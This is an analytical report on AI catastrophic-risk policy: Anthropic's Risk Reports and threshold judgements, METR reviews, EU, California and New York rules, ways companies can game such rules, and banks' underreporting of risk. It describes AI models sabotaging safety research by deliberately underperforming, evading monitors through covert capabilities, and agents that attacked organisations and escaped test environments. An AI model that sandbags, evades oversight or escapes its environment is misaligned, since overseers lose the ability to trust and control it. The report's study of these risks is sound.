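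Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. According to Anthropic's (2026) log, the second revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and still appeared current in early December.

### From four threats to verbal ratings

For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic first chose four threats to examine. One criterion was "expected" damages, which it defines in the same way as expected loss. It sometimes roughly estimates this total and sometimes only reasons informally about which threats would score highest. It also considered whether AI clearly adds to the danger and whether history makes the scenario credible.

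| Threat | Possible severity | February rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI models sabotage the organisations that use them | Nearly as large as the other top threats | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and upsets the balance of power | Possibly several times any other threat | Very low |
| Small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Comparable to major pandemics | Very low but not negligible |
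| Better-resourced groups make novel weapons | Far beyond COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The ratings seem to describe mainly how likely a catastrophe is, since the threat with the highest stakes has the lowest rating. That makes the threats hard to compare. Suppose "very low", the rating for automated research, means a 1 in 10,000 chance a year, and "low", the rating for novel weapons, means 1 in 1,000. If a catastrophe from automated research would be ten times as bad, the two threats have the same expected loss, though the ratings make automated research look much safer.

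Anthropic did some arithmetic on the severity of sabotage. An AI that sabotaged safety research would cause harm mainly by making a later catastrophe more likely. If that catastrophe has likelihood *p* and severity *s*, and sabotage raises the likelihood by half, then

extra expected harm = 0.5*p* × *s*

This is half the expected harm of the original catastrophe, but only if the sabotage succeeds. Anthropic gave no numerical probability of success. It considered success very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex tasks and people closely checked their work, and "highly plausible" if models worked like senior engineers with little oversight. For automated research, its staff did not agree on a likelihood.

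To assess the current risk of sabotage, Anthropic described eight ways a model could commit it. For each, Anthropic judged how often the model would have to misbehave, how complex its actions would have to be, and whether each obstacle was strong, moderate or weak. For example, a model could ruin safety research by often doing slightly worse work than it could. This would take many simple actions. Anthropic rated monitoring as a weak obstacle to it, so it relied mostly on evidence that the model had no tendency to behave this way. Anthropic did not use a formula to combine these grades into the overall rating.

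Even where Anthropic had a numerical cut-off, it made the final decision by judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one set of AI research tasks, and a score below 0.6 would have ruled out its being equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 technical staff, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. The staff estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

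Anthropic's figures mostly measure what models can do or how much past disasters cost. For instance, Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm in the United States. It gives no overall probability for any of the four catastrophes.

Ratings such as "very low" are also too broad to separate one company's risk from the industry's. For sabotage, automated research and known weapons, Anthropic gave the same rating to the risk its own models add and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. With five such developers, the second risk could be about five times the first, and "very low" might still describe both.

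### The societal cost-benefit test

Having rated the risks as low, Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It counted three kinds of benefit from staying among the leading AI companies:

- It can direct AI towards especially useful work, such as medical research.
- It can make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy.
- It can inform governments and the public about what AI can do.

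It gave some figures on benefits, including discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and a count of more than 10,000 scientists who had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days. But it did not put a value on these benefits or subtract the expected harm from them.

Anthropic acknowledged that it may speed up its rivals, who can copy its models or raise money because of its success. It couldn't say whether faster AI development is harmful overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian governments.

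With every risk rated low, the benefits did not have to be large for the company to pass. Anthropic expects the benefits to matter more to its case if the risks rise. A version of the test with numbers shows how much would then depend on them. A developer would proceed if

benefits − expected loss > 0

with both measured against not releasing the model. Suppose the developer of the three invented releases first estimates that each would bring society $400 million a year in benefits, and later raises the estimate to $1.2 billion.

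| Release | Expected loss | Net benefit at $400 million | Net benefit at $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $300 million | $1.1 billion |
| B | $100 million | $300 million | $1.1 billion |
| C, if safeguards cut the risk 1,000-fold | $10 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |
| C, if they cut it only tenfold | $1 billion | −$600 million | $200 million |

With weak safeguards, C has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, which is 100 times the severity-first limit. Yet it would pass this test if the estimate of its benefits were tripled. The test also treats A and B as equally good, as the plain limit on expected loss did.

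Some benefits come from a company's position at the frontier, not from any one model, so a developer can count them more than once. If staying at the frontier is worth $500 million a year to society, a developer that credits the whole amount to each of three releases in a year has counted $1.5 billion. For each release, the developer should instead estimate how much of that value society would lose if it delayed or withheld that release.

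### The August argument on misalignment

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic gave a more structured argument about misaligned models. It distinguished known misalignment from misalignment it may have missed, which could be pervasive or limited to certain contexts.

| Type of misalignment | How dangerous it is | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
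| Unknown, severe, in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The other three claims support the rest of the argument: models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the skill to misbehave without anyone noticing), the list of threats is sufficient, and the risk that someone has deliberately engineered a misaligned model is low.

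The total remaining risk is roughly the sum, across all types of risk, of the expected harm times the share that safeguards would fail to prevent. A model with strong covert capabilities could make several of these estimates wrong at once, because it could both pass the alignment tests and get around the safeguards.

The argument depends most on a single claim in the case of pervasive misalignment, which Anthropic calls "very unlikely". To use invented figures, suppose this means 1 in 100, and that such misalignment would lead to catastrophe unless safeguards stopped it, which they have a 60% chance of doing. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 250. Raising the safeguards' chance to 80% would only halve it. If "very unlikely" instead means 1 in 1,000 and the safeguards' chance stays at 60%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 1 in 2,500. Anthropic's wording is compatible with either 1 in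 250 or 1 in 2,500.

Anthropic bases its judgement that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It judges that each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" if they are at least partly independent. But if the alignment tests consistently missed some kind of misalignment, earlier models might have seemed safe for the same reason as current ones, and two of the four lines would fail together.

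Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". This change was separate from the one prompted by the gap in its biological classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than its top released one. The company had no plans to release the internal model, but it wasn't slowing development broadly.

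### Low risk from models that may have crossed a threshold

In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it doubted some of the supporting claims. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research, along with an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

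Readers should put less trust in a judgement of "very low" risk when the argument for it is weak, even though a weak argument doesn't show that the risk was high. A possible flaw in a safety report raises the probability of catastrophe for the same reason. Some of Anthropic's evidence was clearly becoming less informative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come close to the maximum score on most tasks in one set of tests, and Anthropic had little confidence in its own estimate that AI progress was steady.

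The August report was less reassuring. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the new code in Anthropic's main codebases. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low and judged that its models had not crossed the threshold.

Models would cross that threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. They would also cross it if Anthropic observed or expected AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the change and further acceleration likely. In the policy's example, a normal year of progress equals a ninefold increase in effective computing power, so two years of progress in one would equal an 81-fold increase. Doubling researchers' productivity is a much weaker condition, because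 twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it was less sure in private. The unredacted report put its central estimate just below two and added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold.

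In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

These conclusions are compatible because a risk estimate covers the harm that current models could cause with their current safeguards, while a threshold for the speed of progress is meant to warn that much more dangerous models may arrive soon. A company would therefore want the threshold to trigger while the risk is still low. The opposite disagreement is also possible, as with Release B, which scores just below its capability threshold but carries ten times the permitted chance of a catastrophe.

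No available measurement could have settled whether Anthropic's acceleration was above or below a factor of two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's later central estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Applied to the policy's example, that range corresponds to an increase of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year.

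The result therefore depended on the burden of proof. Version 2 of the policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Under version 3.4, the automated research threshold counts as crossed only if Anthropic determines that it has been. With an estimate of 1.97, the July models would almost certainly have failed the version 2 standard, yet Anthropic could say that they met the version 3.4 standard.

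Outsiders can't easily check these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication but made no redactions.

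### What happened when Anthropic declared the threshold crossed

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that in an earlier version of the filing, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) probably describes the same event. It summarises in Swedish a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy.

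Crossing the threshold has fewer automatic effects under version 3 than a reader of the old policy might expect. Once a model crosses it, the commitments that depend on competitors can apply. Anthropic must also get outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model if the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. It must show the reviewers nearly everything and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. The stricter safeguards for these models remain recommendations.

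Even the review requirement may not apply immediately, because Anthropic based its announcement on models it expects to build rather than its current ones. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on 30 November. The pause went much further than the threshold required. Amodei presented the company's measures as voluntary steps towards principles he wants in legislation, so they are poor evidence that the policy itself can stop a release.

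### Whether an overall judgement is better than a gate

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that careful and careless developers face a collective action problem, so it is unwise for a company to promise more than it can deliver alone. A promise that a company expects to break under pressure gives the public false confidence.

The old gate had also become harder to use. In February, two weeks before version 3 appeared, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its previous threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already begun writing sabotage reports for its most capable models so it wouldn't have to rely on those assessments alone. If the decision depends on judgement anyway, it is better to publish the reasoning than to report only a pass or fail.

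An overall assessment can also cover dangers that no capability test would reveal, such as biological classifiers not running on some platforms for months, or Anthropic's effect on the pace of the AI race. At first, thezvi doubted that the Risk Reports would be useful, but came to value them because Anthropic discloses a lot of alarming information it could have withheld.

Critics can reply that Anthropic broke a promise. In 2024, Anthropic had reaffirmed that it would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards. It feared that careless rivals would overtake a careful company, but it dropped the unconditional version of its commitment before that had happened. Anthropic can answer that it had always called the policy a living document, but that defence also weakens the promises in version 3.

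thezvi expects Anthropic to change its thresholds as models reach them. The timing of version 3.4 invites that suspicion, because Anthropic revised the automated research threshold just a week before the cut-off date for the August report. The revision made clear that a large contribution from AI doesn't count if overall progress is constant or slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI, and AI brought it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate, but the threshold isn't crossed. Anthropic's reason is sensible, since the threshold is supposed to detect runaway acceleration and progress in this example is no faster than before. An outside body could have made the same change with less suspicion.

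It is also harder for a company to violate a policy that calls for a judgement than one that sets a rule. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and had to report the missed deadline. Version 3 still has deadlines, and about once a year a third party will check whether the company has followed its main procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether the company was right to rate a risk "low".

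The treatment of benefits is the weakest part of the new arrangement. Anthropic decides what counts as a benefit, and the benefits it lists come from its own success as a company, as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Outside reviewers may dispute any of Anthropic's key claims, but the policy doesn't specifically call for them to assess the benefits. It also doesn't set a level of risk that benefits could never justify.

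## How laws and regulators combine likelihood and severity

Lawmakers could set the limit on risk that Anthropic's policy leaves out, but so far they have set only part of it. California and New York define severity by the number of people harmed or the dollar value of the damage, and describe likelihood in words. The EU's Code of Practice has companies estimate both, then lets them choose how much risk to accept.

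### Probability and severity in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Like ISO/IEC's similar definition, it doesn't specify how to combine them. A regulator could therefore follow the legal definition either by multiplying the two, which would treat releases A and B as equal, or by putting severity first, which would not.

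The strictest duties for general-purpose models concern a narrower category called systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, affect the EU market significantly, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. It covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, but a foreseeable harm can still be very unlikely.

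What counts as "most advanced" also changes over time. Read literally, the definition could stop covering a model because rivals had overtaken it, even though the model was no safer. In practice, regulators start from the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years.

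### How the Code of Practice sets a limit

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the voluntary Code that turns this definition into a procedure. A company that signs the Code first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code requires signatories to consider manipulation, although OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework.

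The company then has to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, in numbers or in words. One of the Code's examples is a matrix entry of "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". A likelihood stated this way may be too vague for anyone to check. If "unlikely" means anything below 5%, release B gets the same entry as release C without its safeguards, although C's expected loss without them is 100 times B's.

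To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines tiers, which must be based on measurable capabilities and may also include risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, and the company must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It can use other criteria only for risks outside the compulsory four, and only if tiers don't suit those risks. This is mainly a capability gate. The company must take its estimates of probability and severity into account, but the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give them.

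The Code also requires a safety margin, which has to allow for three kinds of error:

- The model's capabilities may improve after the assessment.
- The tests may have underestimated the model.
- Someone may get around the safeguards or turn them off, as happened with Anthropic's biological classifiers on its contractor platforms.

The Code doesn't set the size of the margin. Suppose a tier starts at 100 points and the company chooses a margin of 10. A model that scores 95 then counts as having reached the tier. Release B scores just below the threshold, so under this rule it would probably count as having reached it too.

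Under the Code, each individual risk must be acceptable, and so must the overall risk. One unacceptable risk therefore makes the whole model unacceptable, though Ziosi and colleagues treated whether it should as an open question. The overall test could also stop a model with ten risks that are each just within their limits. But a company that has described its risks in words has no way to add them up, so its overall judgement is likely to be informal.

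If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead with developing, selling or using the model. The Code has no instruction to weigh benefits at this stage, though a company might include them in its own criteria.

The biggest gap is that companies set their own risk limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they decide how much risk is acceptable but have to fix the criteria in advance, so that they can't adjust them to suit a release. This protection is limited because a company can wait until two weeks before a model goes on the market to confirm its framework, and by then it may already have many of the test results. It can also update the framework later if it records how and why.

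One requirement in the Code is meant to separate the people in a company who create the risk from those who check it. A company can meet this requirement by having a board committee oversee the risk, making the heads of research or products responsible for managing it, and having another executive monitor them. That executive must not run research or product development.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

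Signatories have to give the Commission's AI Office a report by the time they release a model, but they don't need the Commission's approval to release it. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable, what would make that explanation invalid and how the signatory decided to proceed. The AI Office can accept a short interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, get access to models and recall them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, which would be $600 million for a company that sells $20 billion a year.

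OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first to face these powers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. The investigations would cover the Hugging Face breach and attacks on three organisations by Anthropic's agents, which had also escaped from test environments over the summer. The Commission sent both companies questions in October and was still assessing their replies in early December.

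The cases may depend on the stage of development at which the Act starts to apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so that model may fall outside the definition. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. Signatories to the Code promise to assess risks throughout development, so a company could have broken that promise without breaking the law.

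### California's SB 53

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk by these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- The developer's work on the model, or use of it, would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
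- All of this harm comes from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

California law sets a much lower minimum for severity than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. An attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under the law but not as "severe" under the framework.

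The other conditions exclude some very large harms. A million frauds that cost $10,000 each would do $10 billion of damage, but not in a single incident. A $1 trillion cyberattack might also fall outside the definition if a criminal gang closely directed the model that carried it out, because the model would have had human oversight. That oversight would not matter if the gang used the model to help build a biological weapon.

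SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies have to tell investors, the Supreme Court accepted a test for whether something is material that balances an event's probability against its magnitude. If SB 53 is read similarly, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss could easily be material. If "material" instead means that the probability itself can't be negligible, the same risk might not count.

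SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities *could* pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews its safeguards before release or extensive internal use. The developer decides where to set these capability gates, and the law doesn't prohibit releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, which don't have to include a probability.

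SB 53 is stricter than the company policies in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could already get in a similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". If a rival's model gives out instructions for a weapon, a developer can't use this exclusion to ignore the same instructions from its own model. The EU's Code is more lenient on security, because signatories don't have to meet its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

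Regulators could eventually use incident reports to check how likely these harms are. For rare catastrophes, records of near misses would be the most useful, but most of SB 53's categories of critical incident require actual injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Code is broader, requiring signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

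### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed one version in December 2025 and a very different one in March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, compares the two.

| | Original version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
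| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Wording on the risk | "Unreasonable" | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Release of a model above the limit | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | Not required |
| Highest fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |

The original version banned the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts might have read this as a test that weighs the risk against the cost of preventing it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. For release A, the misuse filter considered earlier would save an average of $60 million a year. Under Hand's test, leaving it out would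 be unreasonable if it cost $20 million a year, but not if it cost $100 million.

This test works badly for release B because it depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The original bill may also have set a higher bar for likelihood. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If "probable" means more likely than not, which is not how lawyers always read it, the bill would have covered none of the three releases.

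The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, copies the definition of catastrophic risk and most of the duties in California's SB 53. Its legislative findings still call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". SB 53 has nearly the same sentence, but in both laws it is a statement of intent, not a duty.

The amendment also lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services write rules, including extra reporting requirements, a power that California lacks. The office could perhaps require developers to state a probability, which neither state's law does now.

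### Releases A, B and C under the legal definitions

The American definitions apply to each hypothetical release only if its harm fits one of the listed kinds of conduct. If it does, the results under the texts are as follows.

| Text | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Not severe enough | Severe enough, but perhaps too unlikely to be "material" | Severe enough, but "material" may depend on the safeguards |
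| Original RAISE Act | Severe enough, if the risk is "unreasonable" | Severe enough, if the risk is "unreasonable" | Severe enough, if the risk is "unreasonable" |
| EU AI Act and Code | Capability probably too low for a systemic risk | Depends on the safety margin | Depends on the company's own limit |

A's loss is exactly $1 billion, so it falls one dollar short of SB 53's threshold, but the original RAISE Act would have counted it. SB 53 also excludes falls in the value of shares, so a $1.5 billion estimate that includes $600 million of share losses drops to $900 million. The law counts damage to intangible property but doesn't specify whether that includes sales a business loses while its computers are down.

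C shows a different gap, because SB 53's definition doesn't specify whether the risk has to be "material" before or after safeguards. The law's duties suggest before, since the developer first assesses whether the model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and then applies safeguards based on the result. On that reading, C counts as a catastrophic risk despite its safeguards. A developer could still argue that a risk is no longer material once safeguards have nearly removed it.

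### Federal proposals in 2026

Congress has not set any of these limits in law. In March the White House was urging it to override state AI laws, and an override could affect both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Because the bill bans kinds of system, applying it would not require estimating the probability of a catastrophe. In this it resembles aviation's ban on designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic. The difficulty would instead be defining the traits without outlawing harmless systems or missing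 dangerous ones.

Anthropic (2026) proposed something closer to a gate in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework's definition of catastrophic risk follows SB 53's. It would require large developers to publish a report at least every six months on the risk that remains, after safeguards, from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. An independent evaluator would review each report and state whether it disagreed with the overall level of risk reported.

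Anthropic also sets out ways for a government agency to block unsafe models. The agency could act if a required report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time and access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

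This last condition is a gate on residual risk, but its limit is the word "significant", so two evaluators who agreed on B's 1 in 10,000 chance could still disagree about whether it was significant. B would at least be reviewed, because the reports would cover a developer's models whether or not they had crossed a capability threshold. The proposal doesn't mention benefits as a defence, but the agency could take them into account because it *may* act, rather than must.

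In November, Amodei listed five principles for federal legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without people), and pacing the frontier. A speed limit would be a new kind of gate, restricting how fast capabilities improve rather than how capable or risky any one model is.

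### The World Internet Conference and the Seoul commitments

The researchers Zeng Yi, in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, at the University of Cambridge, jointly led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). A Chinese team wrote it, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent as well as European organisations. It is a set of recommendations and doesn't represent any country's position. It sorts risks by how they unfold:

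| Kind of harm | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Frequent and fast-spreading | Respond promptly and contain it |
| Builds up slowly | Monitor it and adjust early |
| Potentially widespread and hard to reverse | Test before release, set capability thresholds in advance and keep ways to shut the system down |
| Other | Routine oversight and periodic review |

This puts severity and irreversibility ahead of likelihood for the worst harms. The conference's experts thought the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe were too poorly understood to predict, so they recommended precautions that don't depend on estimating its probability. They gave no figure for how widespread a harm has to be. Their survey of 24 countries also suggests that many governments could not yet enforce such thresholds. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on indicators such as the capacity to control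 how AI systems are deployed.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024 had already agreed to set thresholds in advance, but they chose their own definitions of "intolerable" risk and didn't have to state a likelihood. California's legislature later acknowledged that the major developers had published frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. SB 53 required large developers to publish their frameworks but let them choose their own thresholds.

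Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce.

### Who has to prove that a model is safe

The burden of proof matters most for rare catastrophes. Suppose the law capped the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss at 1 in 100,000, and the evidence on a model was consistent with anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The developer could not release the model if it had to show that the risk was below the limit, but the regulator could not stop the release if it had to show that the risk was above the limit. Risk estimates for epidemics and cyberattacks have ranges wide enough that the burden of proof would often decide whether a model could be released.

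| Text | Must the company state a likelihood? | Who has to show what? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, but words are enough | The company has to justify the risk as acceptable under its own criteria |
| SB 53 | No | The state has to show that the company broke a reporting rule or its own framework |
| Original RAISE Act | Apparently not | The state would probably have had to show that the risk was unreasonable |
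| Anthropic's proposal | It has to assess the remaining risk, in no set form | The company has to produce the reports, and the agency has to point to a violation |

The Code comes closest to making companies prove safety, because a signatory that can't justify the risk has to stop. But if the Commission thinks a company's risk limit is too high, it may have trouble showing that the company broke the law, because the AI Act sets no limit of its own.

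SB 53 puts much less of the burden on developers. Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer that honestly and reasonably rated B's risk as negligible would not have broken that rule, even if the $1 trillion loss later occurred.

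Anthropic's proposal would make a missing or inadequate evaluation a violation in itself, so a developer could not benefit from leaving a risk unexamined. But to prevent overreach, Anthropic suggests the option of barring the agency from acting on its own risk assessment. The agency then could not block B if the developer and its evaluator both concluded it was safe, even if the agency's own experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100.

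## How each kind of rule can be gamed

When a rule relies on a company's own estimates, the company gains by underestimating its risks, and it can do so without lying. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that AI companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold, intentionally or not. If an analyst multiplies five uncertain quantities and picks a figure 30% too low for each, the product falls by 83%, although no single choice looks strange. An expected loss of $800 million would become about $134 million, which is below the invented limit of $150 million.

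Release C shows what a developer would have to change under each rule. Suppose C's safeguards actually cut the risk only tenfold, leaving a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion loss.

| Rule | Honest result | Input to shade | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of at most $150 million | $1 billion, fail | Effect of the safeguards | From tenfold to 67-fold |
| Capability gate | Above the threshold, so C needs a safeguards review | Test score | To just below the threshold |
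| At most a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100 billion or more | 1 in 1,000, fail | Size of the loss | From $1 trillion to $99 billion |

If C is only slightly above the capability threshold, a small change in the test would put it below the threshold, and C would avoid the safeguards review. Calling the loss $99 billion would also cut the expected loss to $99 million, so that one change would get C past two of the rules.

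### Small probabilities and split risks

A rule that multiplies likelihood by severity is easiest to game by understating a small probability that nobody can check. Release B passes the expected-loss limit with a reported chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 a year, but would fail at 1 in 5,000. Even a century of records would hardly help tell the two figures apart, because the chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time is 99% under the first and 98% under the second.

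A company can also split one large risk into several that are each below the limit, for example by selling a model with an expected loss of $400 million as five products with expected losses of about $80 million each. A limit on the total would prevent this, but only if the company can't choose which products count towards it.

### What banks did with their own risk models

Banking has a much longer record of rules that depend on companies' own estimates. Banks need capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Under the international Basel rules in force in the 2000s, a bank needed capital for its trading equal to at least three times its own estimate of its ten-day value at risk at the 99% level (the loss it had a 1% chance of exceeding), so a bank that reported less risk needed less capital.

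*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) checks these reports against banks' actual losses. If a bank's 99% value at risk is accurate, its losses should exceed that figure on about one trading day in 100, or 0.63 times a quarter, however much risk the bank takes. The paper uses 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks between 2002 and 2013.

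Banks averaged 0.54 excess losses a quarter, close to what accurate reports would produce. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more excess losses in the next quarter, over twice the overall average. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter.

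The banks worst prepared for the crisis may have lost capital just as their models failed, without misreporting anything. Begley and colleagues tested this using a cut-off in the rules. A bank with five or more excess losses in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. Once it has crossed the cut-off, it already faces much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from further underreporting. Banks just above the cut-off had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below it. Banks that have just crossed it may also be in a more volatile market, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

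Banks probably underreported risk through their choice of assumptions. When they were short of capital, their reported risk responded less to past swings in the stock market, which suggests that they were using their discretion over how much volatility to assume. The link between low capital and excess losses was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, so the reports were less informative at the times regulators most needed them.

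*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2014) studied loans instead of trading. German banks had switched to using their own models to calculate capital requirements at different times, so the researchers could compare loans made under the two systems. They found that the banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual ones. If a bank predicts that 2% of its loans will default and 3% do, it has missed a third of the defaults.

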